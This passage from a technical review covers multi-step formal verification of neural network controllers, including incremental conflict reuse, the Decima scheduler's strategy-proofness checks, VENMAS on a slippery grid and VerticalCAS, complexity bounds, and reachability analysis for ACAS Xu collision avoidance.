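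*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reuses conflicts, which are combinations of ReLU settings that the verifier has ruled out, such as "unit 3 is active and unit 8 is inactive". A conflict remains valid for a later query on the same network if the later query's input set and forbidden output set lie within the earlier ones, because any input that produced the combination in the later query would also have produced it in the earlier one. The verifier can then skip every branch that contains the conflict. A separate solver for true-or-false constraints finds these branches and works out which other settings the conflicts force.

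Elsaleh and colleagues added this method to the verifier Marabou. The speedup was largest on queries that Marabou had to split, which it does by halving the input region whenever it runs out of time. On 491 queries from the training of safety certificates for a spacecraft docking controller, the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. When they searched for the largest perturbation that leaves a digit classifier's answer unchanged, the average fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds.

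They did not test the method on traces, but a complete encoding has the structure the method needs, because extending a trace adds constraints and removes none. If the solver rules out a combination of settings while checking whether v4 can come next, that combination stays impossible in every trace that continues with v4. It may become possible again in a trace that continues with v1, because the constraint that v4 has the highest score no longer applies.

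The theorem of Elsaleh and colleagues assumes a fixed network, but a longer trace adds new parts to the network. The theorem's reasoning still works for the old parts because all their constraints remain. It does not work for the incomplete encoding, which replaces the old copy of the network with one for the new state, so a conflict in the old copy may not hold in the new one.

Marabou can also keep the encoded network in memory between queries. A "push" saves the current constraints before the program adds more, and a "pop" restores the saved state. This suits a search that follows one trace to its end and then backtracks. However, Elsaleh and colleagues use push and pop only for input and output constraints, and trace enumeration would also have to add and remove parts of the network.

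A shorter conflict is more useful because it applies to more branches. Elsaleh and colleagues do not minimize their conflicts, so a conflict can include settings that did not contribute to the contradiction. *PICID* (2025) derives conflicts from the proof that a branch is impossible. It removes unnecessary steps from the proof, which tends to shorten the conflict, and keeps the reduced proof as evidence that the conflict is correct.

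A verifier can also reuse the way it divided up an earlier problem. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) introduces FaVeX, a tool for finding the input features that determine a classifier's answer. This requires many similar queries, and FaVeX reuses branching steps from earlier ones. Reusing branching steps requires weaker conditions than reusing conflicts. Splitting a ReLU into its active and inactive cases covers every possibility in any query, so an unsuitable split can waste time but cannot make a proof wrong.

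For bound propagation, a verifier can store a template, which is a region of values at an intermediate layer for which it has already proved the property. If the values computed for a new query at that layer lie inside the template, the property follows and the verifier can skip the remaining layers. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) shows that this reduces the total work only if enough queries match. If a fraction ρ of the queries match after layer k of L layers that each take the same work, the method saves a fraction ρ(L − k)/L of the work, minus the work of building and checking templates. With half the queries matching after layer 3 of 7, the saving is about 29% before that subtraction.

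Das and colleagues found that templates at fixed layers made verification of image classifiers up to 1.91 times as fast, but slowed it by up to 14% when few or no queries matched. They therefore built FastCert, which tries 200 sample queries per image and uses templates only where it predicts a speedup. On average, FastCert was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed method.

Templates are difficult to use for trace enumeration. Das and colleagues could spread the work of building them over 75,000 queries per image, while a short trace search may need only a few dozen queries. Scheduling a stage also changes the graph, and with it the layers of the unrolled network, so a region stored for one graph may have no counterpart in the next.

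The incomplete encoding allows a simpler kind of reuse, because different traces can lead to the same query. In the worked example, the partial traces AA, AB, BA and BB all lead to the question of which actions are possible when x_3 = x − 0.4. A program could store the answer and use it four times. In the ten-step version, 512 partial traces share the last query. Storing answers would save solver calls, but the program would still go through the spurious traces, and "A never follows B" would remain UNKNOWN.

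## What the scheduler experiments showed

In 2022, Wu and colleagues ran vegas with all three encodings on the same set of cluster states. They measured how long each encoding took to enumerate Decima's possible decisions, then compared how many properties the incomplete and proof-transfer encodings could settle.

### Choosing difficult states

Wu and colleagues ran Decima's simulator on 100 random workloads of five jobs each until the scheduler had started a third of the stages. During these runs, they looked for states where the two leading jobs had similar scores, and used the single-step verifier to check whether false reports could lead the scheduler to different next stages. If so, they kept that state and the states two and four decisions earlier. Five-decision traces starting from these states have the known branching point at the first, third or fifth decision.

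The scheduler experiments used 55 states and a horizon of five decisions. A lying user could overstate the number of tasks and their total duration up to tenfold. Each run had 32 threads, 128 GB of memory and a time limit of two hours.

If one job is far ahead of the others, false reports may change nothing, and the verifier has only one trace to follow. Wu and colleagues avoided such easy cases, so their results compare the encodings on difficult states but do not show how often a user could manipulate Decima in ordinary operation.

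### Enumerating five decisions

The first task was to list all traces of five decisions, without checking a property.

| Encoding | States finished | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 55 of 55 | 350 s |
| Proof-transfer | 55 of 55 | 1,129 s |
| Naive complete | 40 of 55 | 3,582 s |

The mean for the naive encoding counts each of its 15 timeouts as 7,200 seconds, so the true mean is higher. The 40 runs that finished took about 2,225 seconds on average.

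Proof transfer reduced the mean time by at least 68% without losing precision. The time reduction is close to the 64% reduction in size, from 25 job graphs to 9, but the match may be partly a coincidence, since solving time does not have to fall in proportion to size.

The incomplete encoding was faster still, by a factor of about three. It often produced more traces and so needed more queries, but each query was small enough that it still saved time on average. It admitted spurious traces in 30 of the 55 states. In one of these, the search visited 203 traces when only two were feasible. In the other 25 states, it produced exactly the feasible traces, although a user would need an exact check to know that.

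### Strategy-proofness and locality

Wu and colleagues then checked two properties on the 30 states where the incomplete encoding had admitted spurious traces. One was strategy-proofness, meaning that no permitted false report gets the liar's job started within five decisions.

The other property was locality. A scheduler is K-local if, whenever it turns to a job with at least K stages left, it picks at least K stages of that job in a row. The experiments used K = 2, so a scheduler violates locality if it turns to a job with at least two stages left and picks only one before switching to another job. The rule also applies to the first decision of a trace. Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether Decima performs well because it keeps an executor on the same job, which can keep the work close to its data. They note that locality is not always desirable, so a violation is not necessarily a fault.

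| Property | Encoding | Proved | Disproved | Unknown | Total time, settled cases | Time per settled case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy-proofness | Incomplete | 19 | 0 | 11 | 14,704 s | 774 s |
| Strategy-proofness | Proof-transfer | 22 | 8 | 0 | 46,099 s | 1,537 s |
| 2-locality | Incomplete | 8 | 0 | 22 | 7,912 s | 989 s |
| 2-locality | Proof-transfer | 13 | 17 | 0 | 28,156 s | 939 s |

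The times cover only settled cases, so for the incomplete encoding they leave out 11 runs on strategy-proofness and 22 on locality.

In eight of the 30 states, at least one permitted report gets the liar's job started within five decisions. Wu and colleagues conclude that Decima's training may need adjustment. Their definition of a violation assumes that the job would wait through all five decisions if its owner were honest, but they don't list checking this among their selection steps. In any state where the job would start sooner, the honest report would itself count as a violation.

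Wu and colleagues also conclude that locality does not seem to hold often, and that Decima's performance must have other causes. The evidence is fairly weak. A single permitted report that makes the scheduler switch jobs counts as a violation, and the selection favored states where two jobs had similar scores, which makes switching easiest. A scheduler that nearly always stays with the same job in practice could still fail this test.

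### Did the properties need a complete encoding?

Wu and colleagues concluded that a complete encoding is "crucial to proving verification queries." Their results for proofs support a weaker claim, because the incomplete encoding still found most of them. Strategy-proofness holds in 22 of the 30 states, and the incomplete encoding proved it in 19 of those 22. It did worse on locality, finding 8 of 13 possible proofs.

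The incomplete encoding was at a disadvantage only in these 30 states. In the other 25, both encodings produced the same traces, so they should also prove the same properties. Across all 55 states, the complete encoding would then still have only three more proofs of strategy-proofness and five more of locality.

All 25 disproofs came from the complete encoding because the algorithm never returns "violated" with the incomplete one. Replaying the solver's inputs in the simulator might have confirmed some violations, but Wu and colleagues do not report trying this.

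The results suggest running the incomplete encoding first and using the exact one only for the states it leaves unsettled. Wu and colleagues did not test this combination, although their single-step engine also starts with the method that needs less computation.

If unsettled runs of the incomplete encoding take as long as settled ones, the combination would need roughly 40,100 seconds for the 30 strategy-proofness checks instead of 46,099, a saving of 13%. The locality checks would take about 50,300 seconds instead of 28,156, because the incomplete encoding settles few of them and is no faster per settled case. The real times would probably be shorter, since a search ends as soon as it reaches a forbidden trace, while a proof has to go through all the traces. The combination would also do better on a set of states that included the 25 without spurious traces. Still, an engineer who expects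 many violations would probably do better to start with the exact encoding.

The program could also continue the incomplete search and run an exact query only when it reaches a forbidden trace. If the query shows that the trace is spurious, the program discards it and carries on. This would give exact verdicts with fewer large queries, but the program might still work through hundreds of spurious traces, as in the state that had 203.

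### How far the results reach

Wu and colleagues trained their own copy of Decima with the published code and settings. Another training run would produce different weights, and the proofs would not carry over to them. The horizon is also only five decisions. Jobs in the single-step tests averaged about nine stages, so five such jobs have about 46 stages, and five decisions cover roughly a ninth of the schedule. No new job can arrive during those decisions.

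The multi-step tests used only five jobs, and it is hard to predict how the method would do with more. In the single-step tests, users could exaggerate up to twentyfold and the time limit was one hour. The strongest configuration tested on the full set solved 49 of 66 queries with five jobs and 226 of 232 with ten, although the networks for ten jobs were almost twice as large. Adding jobs therefore does not necessarily make individual queries harder, but it gives the scheduler more stages to choose from at each decision, which can multiply the number of traces.

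Every verdict also applies to a single job profile. For single decisions, Wu and colleagues define a global version of strategy-proofness, which fixes the shape of the job graphs but lets the true features X vary within a set. It singles out one stage, v_c, as the honest choice, and one job, G_a, whose owner may lie. The property is that the following two conditions together rule out a win for any stage of G_a under the reported features X′:

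- With the true features X, v_c scores at least as high as every other frontier node.
- X′ is a permitted exaggeration of X.

Full coverage would require a second copy of the network for X and a separate check for each combination of v_c and a job that could lie. With five jobs and two frontier nodes per job, there are ten choices of v_c and four possible liars for each, so 40 checks. Checking a global property over five decisions would be a larger task still, because the encoding would have to follow both the honest and the dishonest run.

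Even then, the proof would cover only one set of graph shapes. Wu and colleagues point out that job profiles with fewer than a given number of stages have finitely many shapes, so a program could in principle check them one by one. They expect that doing this in reasonable time would require a way to reason about many shapes together, and they leave global properties to future work.

### Later tests of Decima

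*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a new version of the general verifier Marabou that includes the forward and backward passes of vegas. It lists the Decima study among Marabou's applications. However, its robot navigation example uses plain unrolling to check properties over several steps.

In 2024, Lin, He and colleagues made the scheduler a test case for other verifiers in *NN4SysBench*. They retrained the network and included strategy-proofness for single decisions. The results page lists ten such queries, each with a three-minute limit. α,β-CROWN proved eight, found a violation in one and timed out on one. Marabou timed out on all ten, but it ran without a graphics processor and had far less time than the hour that Wu and colleagues allowed.

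α,β-CROWN needed about nine seconds on average for the nine queries it settled. In the 2022 single-step tests, the strongest configuration of vegas took an average of 777 seconds per solved query with five jobs and 324 seconds with ten. The comparison is loose, because the networks and the hardware differed and Wu and colleagues had picked difficult states. But it suggests that the 2022 running times may overstate what such checks cost with newer tools.

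There was no similar progress on checking the scheduler over several decisions. Lin and colleagues also built a version that chains copies of the network together, but neither verifier could process it because it contains unsupported operations. In the 2026 report on the annual competition by Ladner and colleagues, the entry for computer systems covers database indexes, query size estimates and video streaming, but no scheduler.

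### Other evidence on learned schedulers

Other recent studies measure average performance instead of proving properties. In *On the Role of DAG topology in Energy-Aware Cloud Scheduling*, Hattay, Ngole Mboula and colleagues (2026) trained some graph neural network schedulers on wide workflows, where many tasks can run at once, and others on workflows with long chains of dependent tasks. They then tested each scheduler on both kinds of workflow, with four combinations of machine speed and power use.

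Neither scheduler was best in every setting. When all machines used the same power, the one trained on long chains gave shorter completion times. When faster machines also used less energy, the one trained on wide workflows finished sooner and used less energy, even on long chains. Hattay and colleagues describe these results as failures outside the training conditions, but the two schedulers' average time and energy never differed by more than about 4%. The experiments also scheduled one workflow at a time, so no users competed for the cluster. Even if the average loss is small, a false report could still move a job to the front.

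There is also little evidence from long-term use. Liu, Lin and colleagues, in *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems*, reviewed research on learned scheduling with a literature search that ran to August 2026. They found evidence that such systems perform well under specified conditions, but no common basis for judging their long-term performance in the field. They argue that better model performance alone does not justify letting a model release schedules with less control from other components.

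A scheduler can also discourage lying without a proof about its policy. In *JASDA* (2025), a design in which jobs rate their own proposals, a job could overstate its value to gain priority. After each run, the scheduler compares the declared values with measurements and gives less weight to later declarations from jobs that were inaccurate. A job's first lie can still succeed, and the method works only for quantities the scheduler can measure. It would probably miss users who pad their jobs with useless work, like those at the search company Ghodsi and colleagues describe, because their declarations would match the measurements.

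## Environments that branch: the slippery grid and vertical collision avoidance

In the scheduler model, the search branches only because the liar's report can vary, and each report leads to exactly one trace. Many environments are less predictable. A pilot may react strongly or weakly to the same warning, and a robot may slip on ice. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) lets the transition function return a set of possible next states instead of a single one. A 2021 paper by Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, with the same title, adds a second example and a much faster tool, VENMAS.

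For a state s and an action a, the set t(s, a) contains at most b successor states. The policy is still deterministic, but a single initial state can now lead to up to b^T traces over T decisions. The model has no probabilities for the successors, so a proof must cover even the least likely ones. The policy and the transition function must both be piecewise linear so that an MILP solver can represent them exactly.

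### The slippery grid

FrozenLake is a small game in which an agent crosses a frozen lake without falling into a hole. Akintunde and colleagues use a version with nine cells:

```
1  2  3
4  5  6
7  8  9
```

The agent starts in cell 1 and has to reach cell 9. Cells 3 and 7 are holes. In each step the agent picks a direction, but it may slip to either side. If it picks "down", it can move down, left or right. The following calculation assumes that a move into a wall leaves the agent in place.

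Akintunde and colleagues illustrate the model with this policy:

| Cell | Chosen direction | Possible next cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | down | 1, 2, 4 |
| 2 | left | 1, 2, 5 |
| 4 | up | 1, 4, 5 |
| 5 | right | 2, 6, 8 |
| 6 | down | 5, 6, 9 |
| 8 | right | 5, 8, 9 |
| 9 | down | 8, 9 |

After one move the agent is in cell 1, 2 or 4. It can reach cell 5 after two moves, cells 6 and 8 after three, and the goal after four. The table covers every cell the agent can reach, and neither of the holes, cells 3 and 7, appears among the next cells, so the agent never falls into a hole, however many moves it makes.

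The policy is safe because it moves directly away from any adjacent hole. Every other direction would include the hole among the three possible moves. Cells 2, 4, 6 and 8 each border one hole, so a safe policy must move directly away from it in any of these cells it can reach. In cells 1, 5 and 9 every direction is safe.

With three possible moves per step, there are 3^4 = 81 sequences of four moves. Each sequence produces a different trace, because every cell the agent can leave within four moves has three different successors. But the 81 traces end in only seven cells, and four of the traces end at the goal.

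### Properties of a branching future

A property now has to specify which traces it covers. Akintunde and colleagues use a bounded form of computation tree logic (CTL), whose formulas combine "on every path" and "on some path" with a number of steps. A path is a sequence of states that the policy and the environment model allow. Three examples for the grid are:

- On every path, the agent avoids the holes for ten steps.
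- On some path, the agent is at the goal after four steps.
- On every path, after five steps, there is some way to continue that reaches the goal within four more steps.

The first is a bounded safety property, the type also checked in the scheduler study. The third combines both kinds of statement. It holds for the policy above because the agent can reach the goal from any of the seven cells within four moves. From cell 9, the agent can slip against a wall and stay in that cell.

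### One large query or many smaller ones

VENMAS checks a property by searching for a violation, so it encodes the property's negation. For the first example, the negation is "on some path, the agent is in a hole within ten steps".

The monolithic encoding puts this search into a single MILP. Each step has b binary variables, exactly one of which must be 1. If the i-th variable is 1, the next state must be the i-th possible successor, so the solver chooses a path through the branches by setting these variables. If it finds a path that leads to a hole, the property is false, and the solution contains the path. If no solution exists, the property holds.

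The compositional encoding fixes the branches in advance and creates a separate MILP for each combination. To check whether the agent can be in a hole after exactly four moves, it creates 81 programs, one per sequence of branches. Covering the first three moves as well adds 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 programs for the shorter sequences. The programs are independent, so VENMAS can distribute them among worker processes, eight by default. It stops as soon as one program has a solution.

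Both encodings are complete, so the choice between them affects only the running time.

The monolithic program stays fairly small for a bounded safety property because one bad path is enough to violate the property. The program includes the constraints for the rest of the path only once, whichever successor the solver picks. If n is the size of the description of the policy and environment, the program's size grows at most in proportion to T · b · n.

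The size can grow much faster if the negation contains "on every path". The negation of the second example is "on every path, the agent is not at the goal after four steps". All b successors must satisfy the rest of the formula, so the program needs b copies of it, and each copy contains b more for the next step. The bound becomes T · b^T · n. With three successors and ten steps, T · b^T is 590,490, compared with 30 for T · b.

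For the mixed property, the solver would look for five moves that lead to a cell from which no continuation reaches the goal within four moves. It can pick the first five moves freely, but the program has to contain all 81 continuations of length four.

The experiments did not test this computationally demanding case. All the properties in them concern every path, so the solver only has to find one path that violates the property. The version of the compositional encoding that Akintunde and colleagues used in 2021 handles only this kind of property. It produces its programs one at a time, which avoids storing exponentially many in memory.

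### Results on the grid

Akintunde and colleagues trained a network with nine inputs for the cells, two hidden layers of 32 units each, and four outputs for the directions. They checked whether the agent avoids the holes on every path, and whether it also stands on the goal at the last step. They tested both properties for horizons from one to ten steps, with a limit of one hour per check. The table gives some of the times in seconds, with a single worker process for the compositional encoding.

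| Steps | Avoids holes, monolithic | Avoids holes, compositional | Reaches goal, monolithic | Reaches goal, compositional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.67 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 241 | 1.16 | 2.75 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 3,476 | 10.3 | 8.70 | 0.35 |
| 10 | over 3,600 | 111 | 31.0 | 0.38 |

The network always avoids the holes, and the compositional encoding proves this much faster than the monolithic one. The difference comes from the bounds on the variables. The encodings represent each cell by nine numbers, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. Suppose the agent is in cell 5 and picks "down", so that it can move to 4, 6 or 8. The monolithic encoding needs bounds that cover all three successors, so it lets the fourth, sixth and eighth numbers each range from 0 to 1. These bounds also allow points that represent no cell, such as one with a 1 in all three places. The bounds become looser as they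 pass through the network, and the solver has to complete the proof by search.

In a compositional program, the initial cell and the branches are fixed, so VENMAS can calculate each next cell exactly. The bounds alone then show that the agent is not in a hole, and VENMAS discards the program without calling the solver. It discarded every program for the safety property this way, which is why extra worker processes did not help. The times still roughly triple with each step, in line with the number of branch combinations.

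The ten-step proof also covers all longer horizons, although a bounded proof normally does not. Only seven cells are not holes, so the agent needs at most six moves to get to any of them it can reach. If it could ever fall into a hole, it could do so by the seventh move. A seven-step check is therefore enough, and the compositional encoding finished it in 3.4 seconds.

An even simpler program could find the same answer by running the network once for each cell and following the possible moves, as in the table of the example policy. An MILP solver becomes useful when a state contains real numbers and the program cannot list all the states.

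The goal property was false at every horizon, and no training could have changed this. Whichever direction the agent picks in the corner cell, cell 1, at least one of the three possible moves runs into a wall, so there is always a path on which the agent never leaves. If each of the three moves had a probability of one third, an agent that picks "down" there would stay for ten moves with a probability of 1 in 59,049. But the model has no probabilities, so this path counts as a counterexample like any other.

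### Vertical collision avoidance

The second system, VerticalCAS, is a prototype that advises a pilot whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Every second it issues one of nine advisories, from "clear of conflict" to orders to climb or descend more strongly. It consists of nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network has three inputs, five hidden layers of 20 units and nine outputs, one score per advisory.

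The state consists of four quantities:

- h, the other aircraft's altitude relative to the pilot's own, in feet
- v, the pilot's own climb rate in feet per second, which is negative in a descent
- τ, the number of seconds until the aircraft are no longer horizontally separated
- the previous advisory

If the pilot accelerates vertically by a for one second, the first three change as follows:

- h′ = h − v − a/2
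- v′ = v + a
- τ′ = τ − 1

The environment branches because the pilot can follow an advisory more or less strongly. If the aircraft already complies with the advisory, its vertical acceleration a is 0. Otherwise the pilot can choose a from a range, which for "do not descend" runs from g/4 to g/3, where g is 32.2 feet per second squared. Akintunde and colleagues replace this range with three values, g/4, 7g/24 and g/3, so the branching factor b is 3.

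At the start, the other aircraft is between 129 and 133 feet below, τ is 25, and the pilot is descending towards it. The property holds if, on every path, the vertical distance is more than 100 feet after exactly T seconds. Each T needs its own check, because a path can be unsafe after three seconds and safe after ten.

One counterexample starts at a distance of 129 feet and a descent of 22.5 feet per second. The system advises the pilot to climb at each of the first three steps, and the pilot accelerates by g/4 each time, the weakest response permitted. The equations give distances of 110.5 feet after one second, 100.1 after two and 97.7 after three. With the same advice and an acceleration of g/3, the distance would never fall below 105 feet. The property fails here because the pilot responds weakly, so a test with a stronger response would have missed the violation.

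The violation is entry into the 100-foot band, not a collision. A near mid-air collision also requires a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet, and after three seconds the aircraft are still 22 seconds from losing horizontal separation. Even the longest checks, which cover ten seconds, end 15 seconds before that point. The checks therefore show whether the pilot stays outside the band early in the encounter, but not whether the system prevents collisions.

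At a descent of 19.5 feet per second, the aircraft stays outside the band at every step checked. At higher rates, it enters the band for some steps and eventually recovers.

### Why the faster encoding changed

In 2020, Akintunde and colleagues checked four descent rates over up to six seconds of simulated time, with a limit of two hours per check. The compositional encoding with parallel workers settled all 24 cases, the slowest in about 13 minutes. The monolithic encoding timed out on nine of them.

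For six steps, the monolithic program had 22,116 constraints, and the largest compositional program had 21,198. The sizes are close because most of the constraints describe the networks, which both encodings need at every step, and the three accelerations add few. The compositional encoding was faster even though it replaced one program with up to 729 of nearly the same size.

In 2021 the order reversed. The monolithic encoding had previously run for two hours without an answer at a descent of 19.5 feet per second and a horizon of four seconds, but VENMAS now needed only 0.14 seconds. The new version computes tighter bounds for the states and accelerations, and leaves out the networks for advisories that those bounds rule out. It also ran on a slightly newer processor and a newer version of the Gurobi solver, but these are unlikely to explain a speedup of more than 50,000 times.

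The following times, in seconds, are for a horizon of ten seconds and a limit of one hour.

| Descent (feet per second) | Monolithic | Compositional, one worker | Compositional, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | 0.48 | 170 | 172 |
| 37.5 | 2.66 | 179 | 181 |
| 39 | 67.8 | 987 | 563 |
| 39.5 | 1,302 | 1,855 | 1,109 |
| 40 | 1,761 | 3,184 | 2,167 |
| 40.5 | 1,552 | over 3,600 | 3,435 |
| 43.5 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |

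For the slower descents, the bounds remain tight over all ten steps even when they cover all three accelerations. This makes the monolithic program easy to solve, while the compositional encoding must still go through 3^10 = 59,049 combinations. Near 40 feet per second, the initial states probably lie close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. The bounds are looser there, and both encodings need a long search. More of the compositional programs reach the solver, so parallel workers cut the time by up to 43%.

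The compositional encoding can also finish quickly by chance. At 40.5 feet per second and a horizon of nine seconds, it took about half a second, while the monolithic encoding took 59 seconds. In runs where the compositional encoding had to go through all the combinations for nine steps, it needed at least 47 seconds, so here it probably found a counterexample in one of its first programs.

The two systems suggest choosing the encoding by how well one set of bounds can cover all the successors. The three accelerations lead to similar states, which a single range describes well. No valid states lie between the three grid cells, so a range covering all three consists mostly of impossible states. Expecting violations is another reason to try the compositional encoding, since it can stop at the first one.

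The proofs for VerticalCAS cover only pilots who use one of the three accelerations in each second. The compositional encoding depends on this list being finite. A monolithic program could in principle treat the acceleration as a real variable between g/4 and g/3, because the equations are linear in the acceleration. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) uses a more general model, in which the next state can lie anywhere in a set described by linear constraints. Its method also handles agents with memory.

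### How hard the problem is in general

Without a time bound, no algorithm can settle every case. Akintunde and colleagues prove this by simulating a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The environment's state stores the parts of the tape to the left and right of the machine's head as two decimal fractions. If the right part is 0.21, the next symbol is 2. When the head moves right, the transition function multiplies 0.21 by ten and subtracts 2, which leaves 0.1. To update the left part, it adds the symbol the machine has just written and divides the sum by ten.

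Piecewise-linear functions can carry out all these operations. An algorithm that could always decide whether the system eventually reaches a given set of states could therefore decide whether any Turing machine halts, which is impossible. The construction has one initial state and one successor per state, so the problem is undecidable even without branching. However, the construction requires numbers with unlimited precision, which real controllers don't have.

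With a time bound, every property in the logic becomes decidable. Bounded safety is coNP-complete. It is in coNP because an initial state and the successor taken at each step are short evidence of a violation, which a program can check quickly. It is coNP-hard because it is at least as hard as checking a single decision of a network. Branching leaves bounded safety in the same complexity class as in a deterministic environment, even though the number of traces grows exponentially.

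The full bounded logic is harder to verify because it can alternate between "on every path" and "on some path". Akintunde and colleagues show this with logical puzzles such as "for every value of x there is a value of y that makes this formula true". At each step, the policy picks the next unassigned variable, and the environment branches into one state where it is 0 and one where it is 1. Once all the variables have values, the network counts how many parts of the formula are true. In the property, "every path" stands for "for every value" and "some path" for "there is a value". A verifier for the full logic could therefore solve all such puzzles, so verification is PSpace-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

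The monolithic encoding gives the upper bound. Its program can be exponentially large, and a solution to it is evidence of a violation that can be checked in exponential time, so the problem is in coNExpTime. The problem's exact complexity between the lower and upper bounds remains open.

In *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues prove the same two bounds for systems of several agents that observe their environment through neural networks and choose their actions by conventional rules. Their example has two aircraft, each with its own collision avoidance system, and a property can state that one pilot has a strategy that keeps both aircraft safe. A single unsafe path was enough for a violation in the model with one pilot, but with two pilots, the first pilot's accelerations are part of the strategy, and the proof has to cover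 everything the other pilot might do.

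## ACAS Xu: tracking sets of states instead of exact histories

The exact checks of VerticalCAS covered at most ten seconds and started from a band of altitudes four feet wide. Real encounters can last more than two minutes, and the other aircraft can come from any direction. Researchers who study ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, therefore calculate the set of states that the aircraft can be in at each second instead of listing traces. They do not record how the aircraft reached those states.

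### The system and its 45 networks

ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories every second: clear of conflict (no turn), a weak left or right turn of 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn of 3 degrees per second. The original system reads them from lookup tables. As Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, explain, the tables take up more than 2 GB, too much for older avionics. A proposed neural version needs about 3 MB. It uses seven quantities:

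- the distance to the other aircraft, the intruder
- the direction in which the intruder lies
- the intruder's heading relative to the own aircraft's heading
- the speeds of the two aircraft (two quantities)
- τ, here the number of seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The system selects a network based on the previous advisory and τ. There are five advisories and nine values of τ, so there are 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs. The selected network takes the other five quantities as input and computes a score for each advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Earlier decisions therefore affect the next one only through the last advisory and the current positions, headings and speeds.

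The networks do not copy the tables exactly. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) compares five of them with their tables. Where the table's advisory is a turn, the networks gave the same advisory in only about 57% to 70% of states. Even if the tables were safe, the networks would need a separate safety proof.

Most verification work on these networks checks single advisories. One standard property requires a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues still uses ten properties of this kind, which give 186 queries. Proving all ten properties would not show that the aircraft stay apart, because a turn can come too late, or the system can order a left turn and then a right turn that cancels it.

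### Forward analysis with cells

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, analyzed HorizontalCAS, an open imitation of ACAS Xu with 40 smaller networks. The own aircraft flies at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. A collision here means a near mid-air collision, with less than 500 feet of horizontal distance and no vertical separation. The analysis has six steps:

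1. Divide the possible positions and headings of the intruder into small cells.
2. For each cell and each network, use a single-step verifier to find every advisory that the network can issue somewhere in the cell.
3. Mark the cells in which an encounter can begin as reachable.
4. For each reachable cell and each advisory possible there, calculate a box that contains every state the aircraft can be in one second later.
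5. Mark every cell that the box touches as reachable at the next second. Add the cells at the edge of sensor range, because an intruder can appear there at any time.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until a collision cell becomes reachable or the set of reachable cells stops changing.

HorizontalCAS needed 74.1 million cells. With 40 networks and five advisories, step 2 produced 14.8 billion queries, which took 227 CPU-hours to answer. Each query took only about 55 microseconds on average because it covers a tiny region. The queries do not depend on a trace, so the program answers them once and reuses the answers at every second. The scheduler tool vegas, by contrast, must build a new query for every partial trace.

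The program tracks the current cell and the previous advisory instead of the full history, so if two sequences of advisories lead to the same cell and end with the same advisory, it continues from there only once. Five possible advisories over 80 seconds allow more than 10^55 sequences, but 74.1 million cells and five possible previous advisories give only about 370 million combinations.

The next advisory depends only on the current state, so discarding the history loses precision only because a cell does not specify exactly where the aircraft are. The incomplete encoding in the scheduler study instead loses information about whether the policy would have chosen the earlier actions. Cells keep part of that information, since the program follows only advisories that the network can issue in the cell.

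The analysis still has to keep some history if pilots react late. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed a three-second delay in VerticalCAS, they had to store the last three advisories with each cell. With nine possible advisories, there are up to 729 such sequences.

For HorizontalCAS, the analysis found no reachable collision cell. The set of reachable cells stopped changing 115 seconds after τ reached zero. Further steps would only produce the same cells, so the proof covers all later times in the model. It guarantees a distance of at least 1,046 feet between the aircraft.

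The guarantee applies only if the own aircraft turns at exactly the assumed rates and the intruder flies straight. With slightly looser limits on the turn rates, a collision cell became reachable. Julian and Kochenderfer then retrained the networks to issue turn advisories more readily, and proved safety with deviations of up to 0.2 degrees per second. They could not prove safety for two aircraft of equal speed, or for position errors of up to 5%. Allowing for position errors also made the network queries take about a hundred times as long.

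### How the error accumulates

Suppose a point moves 0.4 to the right every second, and the cells are intervals of length 1. The point starts somewhere between 0 and 1. After one second it lies between 0.4 and 1.4, a range that overlaps two cells, so the program marks everything from 0 to 2 as reachable. After the next second the program marks everything from 0 to 3. After ten seconds the point lies between 4 and 5, but the program has marked everything from 0 to 11.

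The program rounds outward at every step and then treats the added states as reachable. In HorizontalCAS, the same effect let the modeled intruder gain on the own aircraft when a real one could not, which contributed to the failed proof for equal speeds. Smaller cells reduce the error, but making them ten times narrower in each of three dimensions takes 1,000 times as many cells. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore used small cells near the collision zone and larger ones elsewhere.

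Clavière and colleagues applied forward analysis to five of the actual ACAS Xu networks, those for aircraft at the same altitude. They divided only the initial states into cells. From each cell, their program follows boxes of states that can lie anywhere, so it does not have to enlarge them to fit a fixed grid. It also calculates how the aircraft move between decisions, in steps of a tenth of a second. Clavière and colleagues criticize Julian and Kochenderfer for checking only whole seconds, because a collision could occur in between.

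Without a grid, boxes rarely coincide, and their number can grow fivefold with each decision. Over the 20-second horizon, one initial cell could lead to 5^20 boxes, or about 95 trillion. The program therefore keeps at most five boxes. If there are more, it merges the two closest boxes with the same advisory into the smallest box that contains both.

Merging two boxes can add collisions that neither box contained. If the intruder passes on the left in one box and on the right in the other, the merged box also contains the positions in between, where the aircraft collide. Clavière and colleagues could not start with a single box for a similar reason. The intruder first appears on a circle around the own aircraft, and any box that contains the circle also contains its center, where the own aircraft is.

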